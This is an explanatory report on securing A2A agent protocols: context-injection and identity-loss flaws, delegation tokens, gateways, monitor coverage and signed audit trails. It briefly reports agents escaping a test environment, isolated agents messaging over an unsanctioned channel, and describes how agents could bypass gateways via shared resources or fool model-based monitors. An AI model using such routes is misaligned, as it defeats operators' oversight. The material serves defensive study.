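Lotfi and colleagues found this gap with A2ABREAK, a method that searches for flaws in the written rules of A2A version 1.0.0 rather than in a particular program. It assumes that the attacker logs in properly, follows every mandatory and recommended rule, and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed agent cards. Any attack that still works must therefore exploit something the rules leave out.

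Language models first converted the specification into 929 formal statements, with people checking the results between stages. Only 283 of these described how an exchange moves from one state to another. After removing duplicates, the researchers had a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, covering an interaction from discovery to the end of the task. A language model then searched it for paths that violated one of the specification's security goals, followed by an attempt to refute each path.

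Five runs produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities, and the refutation step rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, overturned 4 because existing rules prevented them, and found 1 duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were genuine, a reported precision of 73.3%. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it to find attacks. It proposed nine in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks.

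The paper's other headline figure, an F1 score of 84.6%, is easy to misread. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, this score implies a recall of 100%. Nobody knows how many flaws the search missed, so that recall can only mean that the refutation step rejected no real flaw among the 17 candidates. On 14 other protocols with known state models, the method recovered 210 of 297 transitions, so its model of A2A may have gaps too. The eleven confirmed findings are more reliable than the score because anyone can check them against the specification.

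Four of the eleven findings concern interrupted tasks, such as one that waits for a bank's approval. Besides identity loss, they include an authorisation whose scope can grow and chains that deadlock. Another finding is that a live stream of updates can leak information after a client loses access. The rest include the unattested skills that make agent cards unreliable.

The researchers used formal models to test identity loss and one other finding, as they did for unattested skills, and did not attack working agents. In each model, an agent could break the relevant security rule despite A2A's existing protections, but not once the researchers added their repair.

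### Conversations without an owner

The other finding concerns how agents remember conversations. A2A groups related messages and tasks under a context identifier, which an agent can use to keep a history. Suppose the user's travel agent has told a hotel agent her dates and budget, and that she approves spending $600. A stranger's agent with its own valid login then sends the hotel agent a new request that includes her context identifier but no task identifier.

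The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client start a new task in an existing context in this way. The server must reject a context identifier that doesn't match the task, but the specification does not require it to check who owns the context. The hotel agent may therefore answer the stranger using the user's history. The stranger's messages also join that history and can affect how the hotel agent handles the user's next request.

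A2A protects tasks better than contexts. It checks access to tasks, so a stranger can't open a user's earlier booking, but the stranger can still start a new task that draws on the same conversation.

The attack needs a valid context identifier. A long random one is hard to guess, but it might leak through a log, and developers may not guard it as carefully as a password. In *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, the developer amit-raut reported this flaw in version 0.3.25 of an A2A software kit, which accepted context identifiers without an ownership check, and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10. The security company Mindgard describes a similar omission in MCP's extension for long-running tasks, whose rules do not establish that the caller owns the task it refers to.

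Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which authenticated client created each context and reject all other clients, unless the owner has agreed to share it. Each server can do this on its own, so the fix works in both client-server and peer-to-peer designs. The software company MuleSoft already does something similar in a central broker, which stores conversation memory under the authenticated user's identity and provides no memory when there is no authenticated user.

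Ownership is harder to establish further down a chain of agents. If a travel agent serves thousands of users through a single login, all their requests reach the hotel agent from one client. Recording that client as the owner would keep strangers out, but it would not separate the travel agent's users from each other. Separating them requires the travel agent to pass each user's identity to the hotel agent.

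### A signed record of the chain

To preserve identity, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original user and the delegation chain, which is the sequence of agents that have handled the task. They suggest building it on OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard for exchanging one token for another. A request for authorisation would have to include this record. The user could then see, before she went to her bank, that the payment agent was requesting authorisation through the flight agent.

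They also want the bank's token to specify which service may accept it and to be sender-bound, meaning it is tied to the payment agent's key and can be used only with proof of the matching private key. The flight agent could still copy the token at step 5 but couldn't use it without that private key. AGNTCY has published an example token with most of these elements, but does not issue such tokens yet. The example identifies the user, two agents, the task and the permitted action, and includes a key fingerprint and an expiry time.

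A central login provider could sign the whole record, but agents would have to contact it at every handover. Among peers, each agent could sign its own handover and the receiver could check the signatures in order. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches by giving agents DIDs but having one central service sign every delegation token. Each token also includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to an earlier token can be detected.

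The record lists only the handovers that agents declare, so no version of it can expose an agent that secretly gives its work to another company and returns the result as its own. Sender-bound tokens make some secret handovers harder, because the hidden subcontractor can't use them without the declared agent's private key or active help.

### Narrower rights at every hop

Knowing who passed on a task does not limit what each agent may do with it, so several designs let an agent delegate only a subset of its own rights. If *R*₀, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rights of the travel, flight and payment agents, this rule requires *R*₂ ⊆ *R*₁ ⊆ *R*₀. For example, the user might allow the travel agent to book flights and hotels for up to $1,000. The travel agent could then let the flight agent book one flight for up to $500, and the flight agent could let the payment agent make a single charge of $420. The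 flight agent could not give the payment agent access to the user's calendar, because it never had that access itself.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), which formally defines this kind of delegation, points out that someone must first decide which rights count as narrower. Dollar limits are easy to compare, but it is less obvious whether permission to change a booking includes permission to cancel it, and two companies may disagree.

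Three kinds of party could enforce the rule:

| Party | How it could enforce the rule | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Login provider | Refuse to issue a token with wider rights | Agents that return to it at every handover |
| Gateway | Block requests that exceed the token's rights | Requests that name the operation |
| Receiving agent or service | Check each signed handover back to the first | A common token format and a trusted key for the first signer |

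*Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that standard token exchange can record a delegation chain and restrict who may act for whom, but does not calculate a smaller set of rights at each hop. A login provider would have to add that calculation.

A2A messages are hard for a gateway to check because they have no field for the skill that the caller wants to use. The gateway would have to work out from free text whether the flight agent was asking for a payment or a refund. A request to an MCP tool is much easier to check because it includes the tool's name. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which an A2A caller declares the operation. The declaration could only reduce the caller's rights, because otherwise an attacker could gain permissions just by declaring them.

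When there is no central party to check a token, the receiver has to check it. In *AIP*, each agent adds a signed block to the token, and a receiver rejects the token if any block widens the permissions, raises the budget or extends the expiry. The default limit is three delegation blocks, and tokens for short-lived helper agents typically last only minutes. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, objects that every receiver must run a rule-evaluation program to reject a bad token. That is a burden for small companies, but a bank could more easily justify it because it has the final say over a payment.

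*AgentCap* (2026) combines the two approaches. A central policy engine signs the first token, and the agents sign the later ones. The receiver follows the chain back to the engine's key and checks for revocation at every hop. If the travel company withdrew the flight agent's token, the payment agent's token would also fail at its next check. If the design relied only on short expiry times, the payment agent would keep its rights for some minutes. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that designers must decide explicitly whether trouble further up the chain should suspend rights before anyone formally revokes them.

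The subset rule does not prevent agents from jointly overspending a shared budget. A travel agent with $1,000 could give the flight agent and the hotel agent a limit of $1,000 each, which satisfies the rule but lets them spend $2,000 in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing tokens offline cannot determine which of two holders may use the last unit. A central party can keep a running total, which is a clear advantage of the client-server design. Peers would have to split the budget in advance or coordinate before each payment.

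Combinations of rights can also cause harm. In an example from *Bounded Agents*, a token allows an agent to read documents and send email, but does not stop it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

It is still unclear how well the rule would work in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each hop as an intuition shared by a small number of early sources, not a settled consensus. The rule also constrains only agents that go through the check. AGNTCY supports its case for task-specific rights with an OpenAI evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. This is weak support, because the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw that a narrower token would not have closed.

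### Workarounds at Eon and Microsoft

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the cloud data company Eon describes running into the identity problem while using A2A in its own product. A root agent sends each question to a specialist agent. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent, and Eon used A2A to connect three that had to move outside it. The number of "active customers" can depend on the asker's team and region, so a remote agent needs to know who is asking. Otherwise it answers as if a service account had asked.

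A2A has no standard field for the identity of the user making a request, so Eon put it in the context identifier, along with the application and the session. The remote agent extracts the identity and reads the data catalogue with that user's access token. Eon says this works because it owns both ends of the connection. It would choose A2A again, but wants the specification to add a standard field for the user's identity.

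Eon's method would be risky between companies that don't trust each other. The client writes the context identifier itself, so a malicious client could insert another user's name. Requiring the user's own token helps only if the token arrives separately from the identifier, because a server that looked up tokens by the name in the identifier would give the attacker the victim's access.

Microsoft (2026) describes another system, in which a coordinator agent routes requests to specialists and the message's metadata contains the user's ID. Each solution can work inside its own system, but the two are incompatible because Eon's remote agent would look for the user in the context identifier, not in the metadata.

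### Changes to A2A since version 1.0

Version 1.0.1 followed in May 2026 without closing either gap. AGNTCY wrote in late August that A2A still did not define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The working draft of the next version now states this and adds two warnings. An agent must not treat the "authorisation required" state as permission in itself. It also must not assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for this. The warnings may prevent some careless designs, but they don't give the payment agent the user's identity.

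Lotfi and colleagues reported identity loss and context injection to A2A's maintainers and proposed repairs. The project's steering committee has responded and is working with the researchers on the specification.

Developers have added some protections around the protocol. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports that version 1.1.0 of the Java software kit lets a server control which tasks each user can access. An experimental extension, a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension*, lets an agent request verifiable credentials during a task. According to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026), the agent can verify these without contacting their issuer. The payment agent could use the extension to confirm that its caller represents a licensed airline, but this alone would not reveal the rest of the chain.

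Work on a common format for the chain has been slower. *oauth-a2a-profile* (Liu and Ni, 2025) proposed embedding A2A's call chain in signed OAuth tokens, but only within trusted domains, and the draft expired in April 2026. A newer IETF draft on agent authentication and authorisation, *AI-Auth* (2026), is still a working document. For now, companies that want to pass the user's identity beyond the first hop have to agree on a format with each partner.

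## Watching and stopping traffic from a central point

An agent with valid credentials can still send harmful messages. The flight agent may be authorized to request payments, but a prompt injection could make it request the same $420 charge fifty times. Catching this requires examining the traffic itself. In a client-server design, a gateway can do so because the messages have to pass through it. Kong and colleagues consider the lack of such a central point the main disadvantage of peer-to-peer communication.

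### One message through a gateway

Suppose the flight agent asks the payment agent to charge $420, and the request passes through a gateway. The flight agent may not know the gateway exists. MuleSoft sells a gateway that can rewrite the address in an agent card, so that a client reading the card connects to the gateway instead of the agent behind it.

An A2A request consists of an address, some headers and a body. In the example that Ghumare gives for version 1.0, the address ends in "message:send", the headers contain the protocol version and the caller's token, and the body contains the text. The gateway can process such a request in six steps:

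1. It checks the token, and can refuse a stranger without reading the message.
2. It looks up whether its policy allows the flight agent to send requests to the payment agent.
3. It inspects the text. A simple pattern search can find a card number, while a language model can look for a prompt injection.
4. It logs the sender, the recipient, the time and its decision so far.
5. It applies a rate limit, such as ten requests a minute from one agent.
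6. It delivers the request, or refuses it and returns an error.

Operators can change the order. Counting requests before inspecting them would use less computing power, because a flood of long messages could otherwise overload the inspection step. Logging can also be a condition for allowing an action. *Bounded Agents* proposes a gateway that refuses an action if it cannot reach the store where it keeps its evidence, so that every action it allows is recorded.

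The gateway also has to cover outgoing traffic, or it will miss the notifications that the payment agent sends to the flight agent's registered web address. A filter written for version 0.3 of A2A might also miss the text in a version 1.0 message, because version 1.0 labels text differently. Refusing a message that the gateway cannot parse is safer than letting it through.

Rate limits need adjusting for agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an orchestrator can call a worker, which calls another worker, which calls a tool. If the orchestrator and each worker make five calls, one user request produces 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 calls. A limit based on requests per user would either miss this growth or block legitimate work. A gateway can attach a trace identifier to the original request, count every call that carries it, and stop the whole group at a chosen total.

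Gateways for A2A are still fairly new. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* strongly recommends this kind of central management for agents that outsiders can reach. Microsoft's gateway service supports A2A as a preview feature with some limitations.

### What a control point needs

Security engineers call a checkpoint a "reference monitor" if it is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". The idea dates from 1972, and this wording comes from the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, as reproduced on CSF Tools' *AC-25* page.

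"Always invoked" means that every message passes through the checkpoint. Rewriting an agent card does not ensure this, because the flight agent might learn the payment agent's real address and connect to it directly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) prevents this in cloud systems by making protected resources reject any credential that does not belong to the checkpoint, which the paper calls the broker. In the travel example, the payment agent would accept requests only from the gateway, so the flight agent could not use the real address to bypass it.

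That solution needs the payment agent's cooperation. Two agents that are trying to avoid the gateway may find another way to communicate. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) defines a communication channel as any resource that one party can write to and another can later read. A shared calendar fits this definition, since the flight agent could put a message in an appointment title. A control point covers only the traffic that passes through it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages over an unsanctioned channel.

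An operator can close more of these routes on machines it controls. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the point where all data enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. A monitor attached to the agent's tools would detect only the actions the agent declares. The travel company could install such a monitor around its own agent, but not around the airline's.

"Tamperproof" means that the agents cannot alter the checkpoint. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never pay the same bill twice", does not meet this requirement. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the model receives such a rule in the same input as the untrusted data, so the data can override it. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the rule. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes one such system, Omega, whose policy engine parses each A2A call, extracts the relevant fields, and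 either forwards the call or returns an error. The agent can't change the engine or read its rules.

The third condition is that people can check whether the rules work as intended, because even a small program can contain mistakes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agent software and a proof that the gate enforces its rules, provided that every action passes through it. While verifying the gate, the researchers found two bugs in their own code. They also wrote a tool to find actions that bypass the gate, but it misses some calls that a program constructs while running, as well as calls inside other companies' code.

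A language model that inspects messages does not meet this third condition. Nobody can test every sentence it might receive, and *Ring-0 by Default* notes that a model used as a monitor still reads text that the watched agent controls. The flight agent could write a message aimed at both the inspector and the payment agent. A sensible arrangement would let ordinary code decide who may contact whom and how much they may spend, and let the model only add refusals. An attacker who fooled the model would then still be bound by the fixed rules.

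### How much of a mesh a partial monitor covers

A hub can see every message it relays. In a full mesh, an operator that can monitor only some agents sees only the messages those agents send or receive.

Suppose the operator monitors *k* of *n* agents. The links it can't see are those between two of the remaining *n* − *k* agents, so the share of pairs it sees is:

1 − C(*n* − *k*, 2) / C(*n*, 2)

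Here C(*m*, 2) = *m*(*m* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among *m* agents. In a mesh of 20 agents, an operator that monitors five of them sees 85 of the 190 pairs, or 44.7%, and misses the 15 × 14/2 = 105 pairs among the other 15.

| Agents monitored (of 20) | Pairs seen (of 190) | Share of pairs | Share of two-hop chains seen in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 85 | 44.7% | 29.4% |
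| 10 | 145 | 76.3% | 63.2% |
| 15 | 180 | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| 19 | 190 | 100% | 100% |

Monitoring half the agents covers about three quarters of the pairs, as the third column shows, but many harmful actions involve more than one link. If the travel agent delegates to the flight agent, which delegates to the payment agent, the operator sees both links only if it monitors the flight agent or both of the others. The last column gives the chance of seeing both links when the three agents are picked at random. With five monitored agents, the operator would see fewer than a third of such chains in full.

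The formula counts pairs of agents rather than messages, and real traffic is uneven, so an operator that monitors the five busiest agents may see far more than 44.7% of the messages. But the figure is not the chance of catching an attack. An attacker that knows which agents the operator monitors can use two of the others, and the operator will see none of the messages between them. The formula also holds only if monitoring still works when the monitored agent is compromised, so here too the monitor has to run outside the agent.

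Ownership often decides how large *k* can be. A company that runs all 20 agents can monitor every one of them, even if they send their messages directly to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. When one organisation governs every agent, its controls can reach the whole system. When several organisations share an agreed set of rules, none of them has that reach. When agents meet on public infrastructure without any common authority, controls depend largely on collective action.

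### What a central view makes possible

Some problems become visible only when someone compares messages from several agents. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for agents whose messages differ from the rest. It turns each agent's response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines this list with the average for the agents connected to that agent and the average for the whole system. Agents that differ most from the others receive the highest anomaly scores, and the system cuts their links.

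The detector learns from normal conversations with artificial distortions added, so it needs no examples of real attacks. The researchers tested it on four network structures and three types of attack. It works on meshes as well as stars, but it needs a response from every agent to compute the average for the whole system. An operator that sees half the agents could compute only a partial average. The method also depends on honest agents setting the norm. If most agents repeated the same false claim, the honest ones would look unusual and might lose their links.

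A central party can also stop a task that would otherwise never end. Kong and colleagues give the example of two agents writing a chess program, where one keeps producing incorrect rules and the other keeps asking for corrections. A central server that follows the task can cut the connection or send a stop signal. For peer-to-peer networks, Kong and colleagues propose a coordinator at each access point that ends an exchange after a set number of rounds without progress. That would stop a loop between two agents, but a loop through five companies might look like normal business at each access point. Each coordinator also reintroduces a small point of central control.

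*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports the best measurements of a checkpoint. Before the receiving agent's model runs, the system verifies the caller's key and certificate, then compares the caller's model, tools and system prompt with an approved version. After that, it checks each database read or write the receiving agent attempts, including repeated transactions and bulk reads.

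Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attack scenarios between two simulated organisations, using five language models. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The starting figure is well above zero because the models sometimes refused the harmful requests themselves.

| Attack | Stopped without the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller has no credentials | 20% | 100% |
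| Different model secretly replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| Attacker changes the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Partner organisation is compromised and its access revoked | 37% | 93% |

Most of the 100% figures are unsurprising, because a program that compares two fingerprints will find a difference every time. The results without the checks are more useful. Some models carried out attacks that others refused, so a company that relied on the model's judgement could become less safe just by changing models. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. But the whole simulation ran in one process, so this figure excludes the network trip to a separate gateway. It also excludes screening text for hidden instructions, which the system does not attempt.

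### Messages that a gateway cannot read or judge

When two A2A agents connect directly, HTTPS encrypts their messages along the whole route. If a gateway inspects the traffic, each agent instead has an encrypted connection to the gateway, which can read every message it passes on. Agents can prevent this by encrypting the content itself so that only the recipient can read it, and ANP includes this end-to-end encryption. The gateway can then still record which agents exchange messages, when, and how much they send, but it can't check whether a message contains a booking or a stolen passport number.

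An operator can respond by giving the gateway the keys, but then the encryption is no longer end-to-end. The operator can also refuse all messages that the gateway can't read, but that would exclude partners that require confidentiality. In most cases, it is better to inspect the text where it is readable anyway. The airline could check the flight agent's message before encrypting it, and the payment company could check it after decryption. No outside gateway would need to read it, but each company would have to trust the other's checks or repeat them. Even when the gateway can't read messages, it can still block a sender, limit its rate or cut a link.

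Readable messages can be just as hard to judge. *Kairos* explains that whether an action is authorised often depends on where a piece of data came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only estimate the data's origin, and nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that must either allow or refuse an action will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

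Because harmful messages are usually rare, a filter can block many more legitimate messages than malicious ones. Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 messages a day, ten of which are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block nine attacks and about 100 legitimate messages. More than nine in ten blocked messages would be legitimate. The operator could loosen the filter to block fewer of them, but it would then miss more attacks.

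*Kairos* proposes a third option, holding an action while the agent continues working. If the monitor later approves the action, it takes effect. Otherwise, the system discards it and informs the agent. This notice is essential because a travel agent unaware of the refusal might tell the user that she had a ticket. Holding works well for changes to a company's own files. It is less useful for a payment that another company is waiting for, because the user may lose the fare during the delay.

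A filter can also classify every message correctly and still miss an attack spread across several of them. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey research in which each tool call looks harmless but the full sequence is unsafe. For example, the hotel agent might ask for the guest's name in one message, her travel dates in the next and her home address in a third. A burglar could combine these to work out when her house will be empty. A hub that keeps the whole conversation is more likely to detect this than an agent that handles one request. Jing and colleagues suggest that separating memory and privileges, and monitoring the pattern of connections, may stay effective longer than filtering text. The work they survey makes this plausible, but they did not test it themselves.

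It also matters whether a filter inspects incoming messages, outgoing messages, or both. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a layer that works like a firewall for agents and inspects the meaning of incoming messages. The layer has to verify agents discovered during a task before they can join, and it continues to inspect their messages afterwards. For security, the design concentrates on incoming messages. A filter that inspected only those could stop a prompt injection from the hotel agent, but could not stop a travel agent from sending the hotel too much information about its user.

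### What happens inside a remote agent

Because A2A agents are opaque, a gateway can monitor the request to the flight agent and the reply, but not what the agent does in between. The reply "booking confirmed" looks the same whether or not the agent also copied the user's passport number to a database.

The airline can put a second gateway between its agent and its tools, and *Bounded Agents* describes one. This gateway helps the airline, but the travel company gets no more information unless the airline shares the records.

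Nguyen and Husain partly answer this with a design that lets the receiving company check which model, tools and system prompt the calling agent uses. The caller's organisation puts the approved configuration in a signed identity token, and each request includes a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiver can compare the two and detect whether an intruder has changed the airline's agent. The design offers much less protection against a dishonest airline, which could approve a harmful prompt itself.

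The simulation also simplified this step by comparing the configurations within a single process, without signed reports from a separate machine. It ran the comparison only when a request first entered the group of organisations, so it did not check agents further along the chain. The payment agent in the travel example could therefore be running a modified model undetected.

### The cost of one party reading everything

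To inspect the travel agent's messages, a central gateway has to read the user's name, travel dates, passport details and budget, as well as the prices that competing hotels offer. Employees may accept this from their employer's systems within one company, but a gateway that serves several companies gives its operator information that no single participant would otherwise have. A booking platform that ran the gateway could learn which hotels accept low offers and use this in its own negotiations.

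Logging increases the exposure because the data remains after the message is delivered. The A2A Protocol guide recommends detailed logs on both sides but warns against including unnecessary sensitive information in messages. These goals can conflict, because a full log helps investigators reconstruct an attack but also exposes more data if it is stolen.

The operator can record less by storing only the sender, recipient, time and a hash of each message, or by removing card numbers before logging the text. A hash can later confirm that a copy of a message matches the original, but it can't recover a lost message. Even a list of contacts may reveal private information. If a user's agent contacts a cancer clinic and then a nearby hotel, an observer could guess the reason for the trip without reading the messages.

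A gateway that reads all traffic is also an obvious target. Kong and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on agent servers, based on research showing that they concentrate on the controller in centrally controlled computer networks. An intruder would see the traffic the operator sees and might also be able to change messages, which can spread the damage to every agent behind the gateway.

An attacker may also overload the gateway. Kong and colleagues describe "task flooding", in which someone submits many long or demanding tasks until the server can't handle any others. They recommend spreading the load over several machines and limiting how many tasks one agent can submit. The operator still has to decide whether messages can bypass the gateway if it fails. If they can, an attacker can switch off the monitoring by crashing the gateway, and if they can't, a crash stops all business.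 *Bounded Agents* takes the second approach with a rule that blocks actions when the log isn't working, so an attack on the log store would be enough to stop payments.

### One gateway per company

Each company can run its own gateway and connect it directly to the others' gateways, a middle option between one gateway for everyone and none at all. The airline's gateway then checks what the flight agent sends, and the payment company's gateway checks what its agent receives.

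Suppose five companies run four agents each. Of the 190 possible pairs of agents, 30 are within a company and 160 are between companies. Ten links between the five gateways are enough to carry all the cross-company traffic. If each company also sends its internal messages through its gateway, every message passes through at least one control point. But each gateway carries traffic for only the 70 pairs that involve its company's agents, or 36.8% of all pairs, as the coverage formula gives for *k* = 4. If three of the companies pooled their logs, the logs would cover 85.3% of pairs.

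Peer-to-peer communication gives more privacy, since no company can read the traffic of more than 36.8% of the pairs without help, while a common gateway could read all of it. But without a gateway, it is harder to see the whole task. If the travel agent hires the flight agent and the flight agent pays through the payment agent, the travel company sees only the first hop and the payment company only the second. Only the airline, which runs the flight agent, sees both, and the others may have reason to suspect it.

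This arrangement can work without a common authority for identity. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, and the others agree to accept its certificates. An authority can certify only its own organisation's agents. In the tests, enforcing this rule cut the success rate of forged certificates that broke it from a quarter to zero. A company can also stop trusting a partner, as in the 93% result above, but every other company has to learn of the problem and do the same.

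*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a similar federation in which a message crosses a boundary only if the policies on both sides permit it. Each company can block a message but can't force another company to accept one or follow its rules. The paper lists delays in revocation and conflicting policies among the design's difficulties. For example, the airline may require its agent to keep booking records for years, while the travel company wants them deleted after the trip. A shared gateway could apply one rule, but companies with separate gateways would have to negotiate one.

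*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) applies the idea to commercial deals. Each buyer or seller has a gateway that signs a commitment only after checking that the agent is allowed to make it. The gateway also keeps a receipt that ties the action to the permission and the policy version in force. This protects a seller from its own agent promising goods without permission, but a dishonest seller that controls its gateway can still cheat the buyer by signing a false statement or refusing to deliver.

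*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for work shared by people and agents, also allows federation when each organisation wants to keep its own rules and records. It advises against making early or regulated systems fully peer-to-peer by default, since participants would have to agree on how to order events, enforce policies and resolve conflicts. In the example, federation would still require agreement, but among five companies rather than 20 agents.

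### Central directories and central rules

In another mixed design, a central directory lists the agents, but they message each other directly. The operator still controls the listings, but it couldn't detect the fifty identical charges or cut off the agent sending them.

The directory can also be divided. Muscariello and colleagues describe a version in which each company keeps its full agent records on its own servers and needs to share only the records' fingerprints with other companies, plus a little descriptive information if it chooses. This limits what a directory operator can learn, but also leaves the operator with less evidence for spotting a suspicious agent.

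*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* separates finding an agent from having permission to use it. This matters here because a listing might otherwise be mistaken for approval. If the companies add a central login service, they regain some of their ability to cut agents off, though only once old tokens expire, and the service never has to read a message. That may be enough for companies that mainly want to exclude bad participants, but it won't help them notice when a participant has turned bad.

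A group can also write its rules centrally and enforce them locally. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* describes this for devices with unreliable connections. A central service distributes the rules, and each device applies them even when it is offline. Time limits and restrictions on risky actions reduce the harm from an outdated rule. A travel group could send all its gateways a limit of one charge per booking. Each gateway could then block a duplicate charge without showing the message to the centre.

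| Design | Central oversight that remains | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway per company, linked directly | None over the whole group; each company can inspect and block its own traffic | A view of complete tasks, a single off-switch and uniform rules |
| Central directory, direct messages | Control over who joins and who appears in searches | Inspection of messages and the power to stop an existing connection |
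| Central directory and login, direct messages | The same, plus the power to refuse new tokens | Inspection of messages; immediate exclusion, unless receivers check tokens on every call |
| Central rules, company gateways | One set of rules for all participants | Immediate updates everywhere and proof that each gateway applies the rules |

Enforcing the limit on charges locally can also miss duplicates. If the flight agent sends the same bill to two payment companies, each company's gateway receives only one charge and allows it. To catch the duplicate, the gateways would have to share at least a booking number and whether someone had paid. They could do that without revealing the passenger's name or the rest of the conversation, but they would need a common record that both companies trust.

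## Keeping records and assigning blame without a central point

Companies that need a common record of what their agents did must first decide who writes it. If each operator keeps its own log, the others have to trust that the log is accurate. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, the program that runs the agent is the only writer of its record. Such a program can protect its log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so that a later change to one entry breaks the chain. But the chain can't show whether the log was accurate and complete when it was written. When the researchers made one program omit or invent parts of its log as it ran, the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

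Reading a record carefully is not a reliable way to detect whether it has been altered. In one study, researchers altered 115 records in one place each and asked three language models to tell the altered copies from the originals. The model that flagged the fewest records caught 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. The model that flagged the most caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Comparing each record with a second one kept outside the program worked much better. In one test, this revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarms on 84 clean records.

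A gateway's log can serve as this second record for every message it relays. Without a gateway, agents have to provide it for each other, for example by signing the messages they exchange. Few existing tools help with this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reviewed published descriptions of tracing tools and found no mention of signatures or protection against later changes. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes. An IETF draft defines a hash-chained log format for agents, with optional signatures.

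### A task that no agent sees whole

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, study a difficult case for record-keeping, in which separate companies run the agents and no orchestrator plans the work. The user sends a task to one agent. That agent does the part it can, decides what remains, and passes that to another agent it chooses, which does the same. Each agent receives the work completed so far but can't see what happens after it hands the task on.

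The researchers attacked AgentNet, an existing system that works this way. They used tasks from HiddenBench, in which each agent holds some of the facts and none holds enough to find the answer alone. A team of four agents first practised on 20 tasks with known answers. It then received 20 new tasks, five times each, with one randomly chosen agent turned malicious. The researchers ran the full experiment with each of two models, the proprietary gpt-6.1-sol and the weaker, open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Without an attacker, the teams solved 91% of the tasks with gpt-6.1-sol and 38% with Qwen3.8-27B.

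A single malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail. It could also multiply running time by up to 3.2 and token use by up to 7.7 (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). It obtained up to 94% of the relevant past tasks that other agents had stored.

These maxima apply only to runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached it in about 70% of runs for the attacks that always succeeded, so such an attacker would have spoiled about 70% of the tasks the team could otherwise solve. The other attempts to falsify answers succeeded in 43% to 86% of the runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. The 94% measures word overlap and covers only the memories an agent had retrieved for the current task, not everything it had stored.

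The stronger model was not consistently safer. Agents using gpt-6.1-sol leaked more of their stored tasks than the 55% leaked by agents using Qwen3.8-27B, because they refused less often. But the gpt-6.1-sol agents revealed only 1% of their system prompts, compared with 33% for the Qwen3.8-27B agents.

### What each agent signs

To make such a chain auditable, Laws and colleagues designed a protocol that builds a signed record as the task moves along:

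1. The user writes the task, lists the agents that may work on it, sets a deadline and signs the message.
2. The first agent does its part. It then writes a message with the work done, the work left, the user's limits and the hash of the user's message, signs it, and sends it on with the user's original.
3. The next agent checks the signatures, the deadline and the list of allowed agents. It also checks that the limits match those the user signed and that it hasn't already handled this step.
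4. The agents repeat this until one of them finishes the task and sends the result to the user with the full record. The user can give the record to an auditor.

In the paper's notation, agent *A*ᵢ sends this message at step *i*:

*m*ᵢ = (ID, *ts*ᵢ, *i*, *D*, *A*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ₊₁, *Q*c, *Q*r, *P*, *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁))

ID identifies the task, *ts*ᵢ is the time, *D* is the deadline, *Q*c and *Q*r are the completed and remaining work, and *P* is the list of allowed agents. *H* is the hash function. The agent signs *H*(*m*ᵢ) with its private key.

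Agents pass the user's signed request down the whole chain, so the last agent can verify who started the task, which it can't do with A2A alone. An agent can check every signature and hash in the record, or save a little time by checking only those of its immediate sender and the user.

### An altered fare

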